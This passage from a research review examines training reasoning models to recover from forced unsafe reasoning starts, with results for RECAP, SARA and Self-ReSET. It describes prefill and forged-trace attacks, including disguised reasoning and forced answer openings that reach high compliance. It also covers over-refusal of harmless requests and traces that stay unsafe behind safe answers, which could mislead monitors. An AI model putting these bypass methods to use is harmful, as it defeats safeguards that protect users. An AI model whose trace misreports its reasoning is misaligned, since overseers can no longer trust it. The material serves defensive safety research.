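Other work suggests that safety training can reach deep into a response without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, and improved resistance to forced starts. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to adopt a safe role instead of memorizing refusals, which reduced the success rate of forced starts on one Qwen3 model from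 6.7% to 1.9%.

### When the mistake is a natural one

In nearly all of these methods, the model being trained does not write the bad start itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether a model that learns to correct inserted mistakes also corrects natural ones. They borrowed the idea of inserting mistakes from self-driving research, where engineers randomly shift a simulated car's position and train it to steer back into its lane.

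The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. One copy of each model learned only from correct solutions, while the other learned from a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. As in Qi and colleagues' method, the training did not reward the model for producing the errors.

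The researchers designed the inserted errors to resemble real ones. To check this in multiplication, they collected 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial ones at the same point in each solution. The artificial errors included the exact natural error at least once in 95% to 99% of cases.

They then cut solutions off just after the first error, had the error-trained models continue, and checked whether the next step acknowledged the mistake. For Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, the recognition rate was 94% for inserted errors and 8% for natural ones. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, it fell from 83% to 20%. For Qwen2.5 on multiplication, it fell only from 100% to 78%, but the share of errors that the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of its failed corrections, the model repeated the original mistake, sometimes right after stating that it had made one.

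The error-trained models gained less than 5 percentage points in accuracy on multiplication. On Sudoku, two of them gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

Two details complicate this result. The researchers measured coverage only for multiplication, and the fall from 94% to 8% came from a different task, so we don't know how well the inserted errors matched the natural ones there. The Gemma multiplication result, with 99% coverage, is better evidence that coverage isn't enough. The natural errors also came from the copy trained only on correct solutions, not from the error-trained model, so the test is not strictly on-policy, though the two copies are closely related.

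Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a step of multiplication is as hard as doing it. That can't fully explain the collapse in recognition, which also occurred in Sudoku, where moves are easy to check. They conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that inserted ones don't. This pattern could also arise if the model learns to flag improbable steps without checking them. That shortcut would work on inserted errors, which are usually steps the model gives low probability, but fail on natural errors, which are often the steps it gives the highest probability.

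Supervised training can do better when the failures are the model's own. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models attempt problems, used an exact checker to find where each attempt went wrong, and trained the models to go back to the last sound step. This raised the share of Sudoku problems solved by 17 to 18 percentage points over training on correct solutions alone. The gain was 72.7 points for finding a path through a hidden network, but in that task the environment reveals each dead end, so the model gets external feedback. The study did not compare the models' own errors with inserted ones, so it can't prove that the source of the errors made the difference. It does show that Wu and colleagues' result is not a general failure of learning by imitation.

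### Does the mismatch matter for safety?

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 corrected far fewer errors than it recognized. Part of that problem disappears in safety, because a model can refuse without working out the correct step. The models were also tiny by current standards, and larger ones might learn a more general skill from the same examples. Tsui, for instance, greatly reduced the blind spot of an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on reasoning traces, although that test also used inserted errors.

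The drop in recognition is more worrying, but it should matter less for forced starts than for unsafe text that the model writes itself. A forced start is inserted text that is usually surprising to a well-aligned model, so even the crude shortcut of objecting to anything surprising would often work. The large gains that Qi, Zhang, Zhu and their colleagues report on forced starts are therefore compatible with the failure that Wu and colleagues report.

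The best evidence about a model's own unsafe text comes from the reset experiment with plain requests. The unsafe answers in the training data came from an existing dataset, not from the Llama model, yet the trained model gave fewer unsafe answers of its own, so some of what it learned clearly transferred. But the supervised stage alone produced almost no resets on those requests, which is close to what Wu and colleagues would predict. The preference stage used the same kind of data, so on-policy examples may not be essential if the training also penalizes continuing an unsafe answer.

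*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the source of the text matters for safety. A small "student" model learned to match the predictions of a safer "teacher". The student became more robust when the teacher guided it through the student's own text than through text the teacher had written. Learning from the teacher's text could even leave it less robust than ordinary safety training did. These experiments involve the same mismatch, though they don't test recovery specifically.

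The mismatch probably carries over to safety, though there is no reason to expect a drop as steep as the one from 94% to 8%. A fixed set of examples also goes out of date as training changes the model's mistakes, so *Self-ReSET* instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's current failures.

### The cost in harmless requests

A model trained to break off its answers might do so too often. The measured side effects are mostly small, but they vary with the model and the training data. Qi and colleagues' model won 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model on ordinary instructions, down from 51.8%. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Gemma model in *Any-Depth Alignment* refused 14.0% before recovery training and 12.8% after. The same training made a Llama 2 model refuse more harmless requests, so the Gemma result doesn't hold for every model.

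AdvChain has the clearest evidence on how to limit refusals of harmless requests. After its training, the DeepSeek model's refusals on XSTest rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%, compared with 42.0% after STAR-1 and 66.4% for a model trained on 15,000 safety examples. The hesitation examples seem to have kept the increase small. When Zhu and colleagues increased their share while keeping the total at 1,000, the model refused fewer harmless requests but became easier to attack. The trade-off remains, although it is much better than with flawless traces alone.

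With a reset token, a false alarm more often delays an answer than prevents one, because the model can still be helpful on its second attempt. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model reset on half of the plain harmful requests even though the ordinary version answered only 5.2% of them unsafely, so many of those resets were probably unnecessary. The resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on average. The model almost never reset on ordinary requests.

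These tests all begin with an ordinary prompt, so they don't measure how often a model with recovery training would abandon a harmless forced start, such as one that a developer uses to set the format of an answer. Zhang and colleagues' preference pairs give some protection against this, because they teach the model not to abandon a safe beginning for an unsafe answer. Qi and colleagues' data contain forced starts only on harmful requests, so their model could have learned to treat any forced start as a reason to refuse.

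## What does reinforcement learning from bad starts add?

In reinforcement learning from bad starts, a model repeatedly continues from unsafe reasoning and receives a reward when it ends on a safe answer. It has no written correction to imitate, so it has to learn its own ways to correct itself. After this training, models recover from nearly all forced starts of the kind they trained on. They recover much less often from unsafe reasoning that led the same model to unsafe answers before training, unless they also trained on reasoning like that.

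### One step of training

Peng and colleagues call their method RECAP, short for "Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling". For a harmful request, one step of training goes as follows:

1. Place a piece of unsafe reasoning, which another model wrote in advance, at the start of the trace.
2. Have the model write 16 continuations, each with the rest of the trace and a final answer.
3. Have a separate safety classifier score each final answer. The reasoning gets no score.
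4. Make the tokens of the better continuations more likely and those of the worse ones less likely, leaving the forced start out of the update.

For the library chatbot, the forced start might be "The reader wants to know who did it, so I'll go through the last chapter." Some of the 16 continuations name the murderer, while others break off and decline. The update makes the continuations that declined more likely.

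"Better" here means better than the other continuations of the same start. If continuation $i$ gets the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}.$$

In simplified form, training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \sum_{t>\ell} \log P(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})\right],$$

where $o_i$ is the whole output, $\ell$ is the length of the forced start and $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote itself across all 16 outputs. The full version also limits how far one step can change the model. As in Qi and colleagues' training, the update covers only what follows the forced start (the inner sum begins after position $\ell$), so a successful recovery doesn't make the unsafe opening more likely.

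The advantage formula also suggests why bad starts are useful. If all 16 continuations get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward and a chance $p$ of a safe answer, a group contains both outcomes with probability

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}.$$

A model that already answers a request safely 99% of the time produces a mixed group only 15% of the time. If a bad start lowers that rate of safe answers to 70%, almost every group is mixed. Bad starts therefore still give the model useful practice after it has learned to handle plain requests.

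### What RECAP achieves

Peng and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's R1-trained models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests had a forced start of 500 words, and the mathematics problems had none. To create the unsafe starts, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote five traces for each harmful request. The researchers kept one that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, or the least safe one if all five passed.

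They compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same prompts and algorithm but no forced starts, and with supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. The table gives the results for the Llama model. StrongREJECT is the set of 313 harmful requests from their earlier experiment, and its forced starts are again the first 200 words from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain disguised harmful requests. The figures are safety scores, except for XSTest, where they measure helpfulness on harmless requests.

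| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.8% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT, forced start | 45.1% | 57.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Fortress | 60.8% | 74.3% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| XSTest (helpfulness) | 90.4% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

With forced starts, the model scored 79.23% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.70% after RECAP. By the lower-bound formula from the section on forced starts, it recovered from at least 37% of the bad openings before training, at least 76% after ordinary reinforcement learning and at least 98.5% after RECAP.

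Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for about 64% of the total improvement on forced starts. The share is the same for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 49.2% to 80.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and then to 98.1% with training from bad starts. Much of a model's resistance to forced starts can therefore come from learning to answer safely in general. But training from bad starts cut the Llama model's remaining failures from about one in five to one in 77, which matters a great deal to an attacker.

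The improvement also extends to attacks with no forced start. RECAP leads by 16 to 18 points on WildJailbreak and Fortress, where the model writes all of its own reasoning. Peng and colleagues also tested several prompt attacks that were absent from training. Safety scores ranged from 52% to 71% after ordinary reinforcement learning and from 79% to 88% after RECAP. On WildJailbreak, the model questioned its own reasoning in 74.2% of cases after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The safety scores are better evidence than these rates, because the experiments with unhelpful thoughts showed that a model can question its reasoning and still continue with it.

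The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain the result. Three people rescored 250 of the responses and rated 82.0% of the ordinary version's and 92.8% of RECAP's as safe. Both figures are within a percentage point of GPT-4o's.

In the same paper, a version of the Llama model with the reset token from the previous section scored 67.5% on forced starts, below ordinary reinforcement learning. Two of RECAP's developers had helped devise the reset token, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the low score.

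### Which bad starts work best

Peng and colleagues varied the forced starts in a smaller experiment on the Llama model. They used 2,000 prompts without mathematics, and only harmful requests had forced starts.

| Share of harmful requests with a forced start | StrongREJECT, forced start | WildJailbreak | XSTest (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
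| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |

The researchers settled on using forced starts half the time as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness, although using them 75% of the time gave better protection against disguised requests. When every harmful request had a forced start, the model did worse on WildJailbreak than at 75%. They attribute this to the model's lack of practice in starting its own reasoning safely. That can't be the full explanation, since the same model still answered 98.7% of plain harmful requests safely.

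Longer forced starts helped up to a point. Increasing their length from 100 to 500 words raised the safety score on forced starts from 93.0% to 98.4%. At 700 words, it fell to 97.1%, and helpfulness on XSTest fell from 91.2% to 86.8%. But the Fortress score was higher at 700 words than at 500.

Scores also depended on the training prompts, with ordinary reinforcement learning ranging from 79% to 88% on the same forced starts. Small differences between settings may therefore not hold for another mix of training data.

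The content of the forced start mattered far more. In another comparison, the researchers trained the model on harmful requests with forced starts of unsafe reasoning, no forced starts, or forced starts of safe reasoning. When tested on StrongREJECT with forced starts, the resulting models had safety scores of 96.8%, 82.4% and 57.8% respectively. Training with safe starts was also worse than training with none on plain requests, with a score of 71.9% compared with 97.4%.

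This is probably because a model can earn the reward by following a safe start without learning to produce one. The algorithm also discards any group in which every reward is above a set threshold, so the model learns nothing from a safe start that leads to 16 clearly safe answers. This result is good evidence that the improvement comes from practice in overriding bad reasoning, since merely adding reasoning about safety to the training made the model worse.

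### Harmless requests and mathematics

RECAP also trains the model to recover from excessive caution. For harmless requests, Peng and colleagues took the forced starts from the reasoning of a model they had fine-tuned on refusals until it refused too readily. The model in training earned a reward if it overrode that reasoning and helped.

On XSTest, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the Llama model's helpfulness from 90.4% to 78.0%, while RECAP raised it slightly. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always cause this drop. It left helpfulness at 90.4% with the smaller set of prompts, and it matched RECAP at 96.8% with the 14-billion-parameter model. The safest conclusion is that RECAP improved safety without making these models refuse more.

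Like Qi and colleagues' method, this training might still make a model too suspicious of harmless forced starts. All the starts on harmful requests lean towards compliance, and all those on harmless requests lean towards refusal, so doing the opposite of what the start suggests is nearly always right.

RECAP seems to preserve mathematical ability. Over three training runs, the Llama model averaged 84.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, compared with 83.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 81.1% before training. On AIME, a harder competition, the averages were 72.2%, 64.5% and 71.1%, in the same order. RECAP's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning there is only about two problems out of 30. Peng and colleagues do not claim that bad starts caused any improvement.

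Reinforcement learning may preserve reasoning well even without bad starts. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 49.2% before safety training and 49.7% after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on STAR-1, the dataset of flawless safety traces, lowered it to 47.5%.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

A second team trained models with RECAP and obtained similar safety scores on forced starts. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 prompts and two DeepSeek-trained models, including the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Their forced starts were shorter, at a little over 100 tokens, and they used the same procedure to generate them for training and testing.

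They also ran the comparison without bad starts and measured how often the trace itself contained a sentence that cited the harm as a reason to stop or refuse. The table gives their results on StrongREJECT with forced starts, and SARA is their own method.

| Model | Training | Safe answers | Traces that recognize the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Qwen | None | 87.9% | 52.4% |
| 8B Qwen | RL without bad starts | 99.8% | 51.8% |
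| 8B Qwen | RECAP | 99.4% | 57.8% |
| 8B Qwen | SARA | 97.4% | 75.1% |
| 14B Qwen | None | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| 14B Qwen | RL without bad starts | 92.7% | 53.7% |
| 14B Qwen | RECAP | 99.0% | 70.9% |
| 14B Qwen | SARA | 95.9% | 77.0% |

Training from bad starts made the smaller model's answers no safer, because ordinary reinforcement learning had already removed almost every failure. It improved the larger model's safety by 6 points, compared with nearly 18 in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Shorter forced starts are probably easier to resist without special practice, which would leave less for RECAP to improve.

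Bad starts helped the reasoning more, especially in the larger model, but many of RECAP's traces were still unsafe. In 29.1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's outputs, either the trace or the answer was unsafe while the other was safe. Only 0.6% of the answers were unsafe, so at least 28% of outputs must have had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. The same calculation gives at least 18% for the larger model. Zhou and colleagues call such a mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", although their test doesn't involve an intention to deceive.

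This is expected when the reward depends only on the final answer. A model that refuses after a page of dangerous planning gets the same reward as one that turns back in the first sentence. If the model wrote the planning itself, the update even makes the planning more likely, because all the tokens in a successful output share the same advantage. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports the same weakness in two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which made final answers safe but didn't reliably make the reasoning safe. Anyone who can read the reasoning trace can therefore still get unsafe content from it.

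SARA addresses the problem by rewarding early recognition. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{trace}}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{answer}},$$

where $N$ is now the number of sentences in the trace and $k$ the number before the first one that recognizes the harm and acts on it. If no sentence does, $k = N$ and the first term is zero. SARA's traces recognized the harm more often than RECAP's, and two judge models that had played no part in training confirmed the gap for the smaller model. The cost was two to three points in the safety of the final answers. There is also a risk that the model learns to write the right sort of sentence without its having much effect on the answer, which would make the trace a less reliable guide for anyone monitoring it.

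Practice with bad starts made the models less likely to recognize harm when they answered harmful requests with no forced start. The share of SARA's traces that recognized the harm fell from 89.0% to 72.8% in the smaller model and from 90.2% to 80.4% in the larger one. RECAP's shares fell by 4 and 6 points. This fits Peng and colleagues' view that a model also needs practice in starting well.

### Practising on the model's own failures

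RECAP's forced starts come from another model and stay the same throughout training. *Self-ReSET* instead collects bad starts from the model being trained. In the supervised experiments with inserted errors, models learned to correct the inserted mistakes much better than natural ones, which suggests that the source of the bad starts could matter.

A separate model, the "streaming guard", labels every token of the model's trace as it answers ordinary prompts during training, judging whether the text up to that token is safe. If two tokens in a row get a label other than "safe", the system cuts the trace at the first of them and saves the request and the shortened trace in a replay buffer. The buffer holds 256 entries and drops the oldest when it is full, so the examples stay current as the model's mistakes change.

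The model then trains on these saved starts before it returns to ordinary prompts. It writes 16 continuations of each, and as in RECAP, only the new tokens affect the update. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise, except that refusing a harmless request also gets 0. The system never adds these continuations to the buffer, which keeps errors from compounding.

Cutting the trace at the first sign of trouble also keeps the task learnable. If the cut came deep inside a dangerous plan, all 16 continuations might fail, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

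Zhang and colleagues checked the guard on 2,935 shortened traces, with GPT-4o as the reference. Of the traces it flagged, 94.2% were unsafe, but this overstates the guard's accuracy because their figures imply that about 88% of the sample was unsafe to begin with. The guard missed about a third of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged roughly 30% of the safe ones.

These mistakes are tolerable in training, where a missed trace is a lost chance to practise and a false alarm only makes the model practise from a harmless start. They are a bigger problem for the recovery rate, which counts only flagged traces. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 traces are unsafe. With the same error rates, the guard would flag 6 or 7 of the unsafe traces and 27 of the safe ones, so most of the model's apparent recoveries would be traces that had never gone wrong. This inflates the recovery rate more for models that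 write fewer unsafe traces, so the higher recovery rates that Zhang and colleagues report for Self-ReSET are hard to interpret.

Their other tests don't depend on the guard in this way. The researchers trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. The table shows the models' safety scores. The Fortress rows have no forced start. In the other rows, the forced start is either the first 50 tokens or the full length of unsafe reasoning from the same base model on WildJailbreak requests.

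| Base model | Test | Untrained | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | Fortress | 49.6% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | First 50 tokens | 13.7% | 31.3% | 38.9% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | Full length | 8.4% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | Fortress | 48.0% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | First 50 tokens | 17.9% | 52.8% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
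| DeepSeek Llama 8B | Full length | 13.0% | 22.0% | 40.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fortress | 48.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | First 50 tokens | 7.5% | 56.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Full length | 2.8% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Self-ReSET did best in every row. When given full-length unsafe reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered safely 2.8% of the time before training, 40.6% after RECAP and 81.1% after Self-ReSET. RECAP did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning in this Qwen3-8B test, though it nearly doubled the Llama model's score. Self-ReSET trains on bad starts that stop at the first unsafe point, so it is encouraging that Qwen3-8B's score fell only 7 points between the shortest and longest starts. But the DeepSeek Qwen model's score fell 35 points, and it still failed about 60% of the time at full length.

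Self-ReSET's side effects were small. Helpfulness on XSTest stayed between 96% and 98% for all three models, and their mathematics scores were about the same as before training or slightly higher. Self-ReSET needed three passes through the prompts, while the RECAP and ordinary versions had six, but this count doesn't include the extra work of practicing on saved starts.

### Why RECAP scores 98% in one paper and 41% in another

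Peng and colleagues did not train Qwen3-8B, but both papers tested the DeepSeek Llama model. After RECAP, it scored 98.7% on forced starts in Peng and colleagues' paper and 40.7% on full-length forced starts in Zhang and colleagues'. Most of the gap seems to come from the second paper's test being harder, since the model also scored lower there without RECAP. The untrained model scored 45% in the first paper and at most 18% in the second. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 79% in the first and between 22% and 53% in the second.

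The second test is harder partly because Zhang and colleagues used only reasoning that had already gone wrong. Peng and colleagues used the first 200 words from a weak model, whatever they contained, and even the weak model went on to finish about 13% of those openings safely. The scores for all four versions of Qwen3-8B in the second test are consistent with a single set of 106 requests. The untrained model answers about 110 of the 250 WildJailbreak requests unsafely, so the 106 are probably the requests on which it had failed. That would explain its score of 2.8%, which reflects how the researchers chose the test cases more than the model's usual ability to recover.

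The requests also differ in how openly harmful they are. StrongREJECT's requests are explicitly harmful, so a model that looks back at the request has a clear reason to refuse. Looking back may not help much with WildJailbreak's requests, which disguise the harm.

Differences in training probably matter less. Zhang and colleagues trained RECAP on different prompts and with a pass-or-fail reward, while Peng and colleagues mainly used a graded reward. When Peng and colleagues tried a pass-or-fail reward, the Llama model's score on forced starts fell only from 98.7% to 96.5%.

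Zhang and colleagues also had to reimplement RECAP because its code wasn't available at the time. Their description doesn't mention RECAP's step of choosing an unsafe trace from five candidates. If they skipped that step, some of the starts may have been safe, and safe starts are harmful in training. But on requests with no forced start, their Llama model did about as well as the original, scoring 98.9% against 99.7% on StrongREJECT and 93.0% against 88.8% on WildJailbreak, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

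The replication is less certain for Qwen3-8B, where RECAP scored slightly lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on WildJailbreak (80.2% against 82.8%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixed bad starts help less as models get better at reasoning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. RECAP raised Qwen3-4B's WildJailbreak score from 80.7% to about 90%, whether the bad starts came from a Qwen or a Llama model.

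Each paper's tests also favor its own method. RECAP is trained on starts from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested on starts from the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. Self-ReSET is trained and tested on the model's own unsafe reasoning, and the test requests come from a collection that also supplied some of its training prompts. Fortress is a fairer comparison, since neither method trained on it and the attacker writes none of the reasoning. Self-ReSET leads RECAP by 6 to 15 points on Fortress, much less than on the model's own unsafe reasoning, where its lead reached 45 points for Qwen3-8B with 750-token starts.

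Even that lead doesn't prove that on-policy starts are better than fixed ones, because Self-ReSET also cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point, refreshes its examples during training and gives them priority over ordinary prompts. Training a version on a fixed set of the untrained model's failures would help to separate these effects. For now, the evidence favours training a model on its own failures when the attacker controls only the prompt. A developer who is also worried about forced starts could use both kinds, because they differ only in the text from which the model continues. None of the models trained in these studies had more than 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much either kind would add to a much larger model.

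## Does recovery survive an attacker who writes the reasoning?

Trained recovery often survives forged reasoning, but most tests have used reasoning that wasn't designed to defeat it. Models trained with RECAP, which practise overriding bad reasoning, still answered 96% to 98% of harmful requests safely when someone else had written their whole reasoning trace. One study found that RECAP models answered safely only 2% to 10.5% of the time when the reasoning disguised the harm. An attacker who controls the generation process or the weights can bypass recovery.

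Resistance to a weaker attacker does not reliably predict resistance to a stronger one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained five models to resist attacks in the prompt, then tested them against attacks that force the start of the answer, which the training had not covered. The average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, so some of the protection carried over, but the rate for one model, Llama3-8B, stayed above 83%.

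### When the attacker writes the whole trace

Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to go straight to its answer. In the library chatbot's case, a finished argument for naming the murderer would replace its own reasoning, and it could decline only by contradicting that argument. The table compares the safety scores from this test with those from the earlier one, in which the model could still add to the trace. Both tests used the 313 StrongREJECT requests.

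| Model | Training | Start of trace forced | Whole trace forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Llama | Ordinary RL | 79.23% | 70.29% |
| 8B Llama | RECAP | 98.70% | 98.08% |
| 14B Qwen | Ordinary RL | 80.51% | 73.48% |
| 14B Qwen | RECAP | 98.08% | 96.49% |

With the whole trace forced, the RECAP-trained Llama model failed on 6 requests and the Qwen model on 11, compared with 93 and 83 for their counterparts trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues report an average relative advantage of 35.4% for RECAP. The difference is about 28 percentage points for Llama and 23 for Qwen.

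The RECAP models lost less than two points when they couldn't do any reasoning of their own. For blunt requests like these, most of their protection doesn't seem to depend on reconsidering the request. They may have learned to rely on the request rather than the trace when the two conflict. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, resisted forced starts well when it could reason but hardly at all when it couldn't.

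Other evidence suggests that much of the recovery happens in the answer. Zhou and colleagues forced the start of the trace in an 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The share of traces that recognized the harm fell from 89.1% to 52.1%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%. They also compared several models' internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. In the deeper layers, these states differed much more just before the answer than just before the trace. They think this is because training usually rewards only the answer.

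Another possible reason is that the model has more text to go on by then. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that harmful and harmless responses are hard to tell apart from a model's internal state at the very beginning, but that this gets easier as the response grows. However, the signal is clear only at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it gets weaker at the last ordinary token. A long forged trace may therefore give the model more evidence that something is wrong, but the model also needs a point at which it uses that evidence. The start of the answer could be such a point, since refusal training has most of its effect there. If so, replacing the whole trace is a less severe test than it sounds.

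### Making the model start again

Recovering once may not be enough if the attacker can push the model off course again. Peng and colleagues tested this by letting the Llama model continue from a bad start, then telling it to disregard what it had written and inserting the bad start again. They did this for up to three rounds.

| Training | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
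| Ordinary RL | 79.23% | 70.29% | 69.65% |
| RECAP | 98.72% | 98.08% | 97.44% |

RECAP's score fell by little more than a point. The researchers report that the decline levels off. This is true of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which failed on 65 requests in the first round, 93 in the second and 95 in the third. RECAP's failures rose from 4 to 6 to 8, which doesn't look like levelling off, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

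The scores may also understate how many requests failed at some point, which matters because an attacker who can read every round needs only one round to fail. If each score covers only that round's answer, as seems likely, a request could fail in the second round and end safely in the third. Between 8 and 18 requests (2.6% to 5.8%) would then have failed at least once, depending on how much the failures overlap.

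The test probably helps the model by leaving its earlier recoveries in the context. By the third round, the model has usually rejected the same reasoning twice. An attacker who could delete those recoveries would remove that help.

### Why these tests are only partly adaptive

Peng and colleagues call both tests adaptive because the tests target the model's ability to question its reasoning. The usual standard is stricter. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who change their strategy to counter its design and spend considerable resources doing so.

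The RECAP tests fall well short of that, because they let the attacker write reasoning but make little use of this power. The unsafe reasoning came from another small model, and nobody selected or revised it based on how well it worked on a RECAP model. The reasoning openings used in training came from a model in the same family, so the test text probably resembled the training text.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Three of the 12 had trained the model on adversarial examples, much as RECAP does. None was a method for recovering from forged reasoning, so the results don't establish RECAP's true failure rate, but they do show that a score near 100% on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will resist a determined attacker.

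The same problem may appear in Peng and colleagues' own experiments. One of their prompt attacks uses a model's weights to optimize part of the prompt. Under that attack, the RECAP-trained Llama model's safety score was 88.1%, lower than the 98.1% it scored when given a whole trace of unoptimized text. The comparison is loose because the requests came from different collections.

By 2026, some researchers had made adaptive testing a condition of reporting a result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only figures from attacks by an adversary who knows the defence, and it identifies the one defence that the researchers couldn't test this way within their budget. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing systems that check an AI agent's actions. The attacker knows the policy the system enforces,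 and evaluators also measure how much useful work the agent can still do. That second measurement matters for recovery training too, because a model that rejected every forced start would score perfectly on an attack test but be useless to a developer who supplied a harmless start.

To meet this standard, an evaluation of RECAP would have to use forged reasoning chosen for its effect on the trained model, state how many attempts the attacker had, and include harmless forced starts alongside harmful ones. A good score on that test would be much more convincing than 98% on unselected text from a small model.

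### Reasoning that disguises the harm

A forged trace can play down how serious a harmful request is instead of being openly dangerous. In the Self-ReSET paper, Zhang and colleagues tested two DeepSeek-trained models on traces of this kind. The table gives the share of safe responses.

| Training | 7B Qwen | 8B Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| STAR-1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary RL | 3.0% | 1.0% |
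| RECAP | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 23.5% | 37.0% |

Self-ReSET, which trains a model on its own unsafe reasoning, did far better than the other methods, but most of the model's responses were still unsafe. RECAP did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on one model and clearly better on the other. The same RECAP-trained Llama model was safe 98.9% of the time on plain harmful requests.

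When Zhou and colleagues tested RECAP on disguised reasoning, their two models scored much higher, answering safely 50% and 56% of the time. Their base models were different and already answered safely 16% of the time, but that explains only part of the gap. RECAP added 34 and 40 points in their experiments and only 2 and 10.5 in those of Zhang and colleagues, who had to reimplement the method. The two teams also trained on different prompts and may have tested different requests. RECAP's true score on disguised reasoning is therefore very uncertain, but even at 56%, the attacker succeeds almost half the time.

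Disguise is probably so effective because it stops the model from detecting the harm. Training on openly unsafe starts mainly teaches a model to correct itself after it has detected harm. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit in their own defence, which opens the reasoning with a safety-related token. It gave limited protection against strong prompt attacks, which they suggest distort the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful. Their defence works when the model still detects the risk but fails to act on it.

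Rewarding a model for recognizing harm early doesn't seem to solve this. Models trained with SARA, Zhou and colleagues' method for doing so, scored 52% and 56% on disguised reasoning, almost the same as RECAP's. Recognizing harm in ordinary requests is apparently a different skill from recognizing it in disguised reasoning.

A model that writes its own trace has a chance to see through a disguised request. Peng and colleagues give an example in which a RECAP-trained model works out what a garbled request is asking for, realizes that helping could be illegal, and changes course. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also works out the meaning but continues towards an answer. When an attacker writes the trace, the forged text replaces the model's own reasoning about the request.

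### Forging the trace and the answer together

An attacker who forges the reasoning may also be able to force the opening of the answer, so the model can recover only in the rest of the answer. Brůna and colleagues found that forged reasoning alone had almost no effect on the three reasoning models they tested. Adding a forced answer opening to the forged reasoning raised full compliance to between 65% and 99% in two of the models, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 1% or below.

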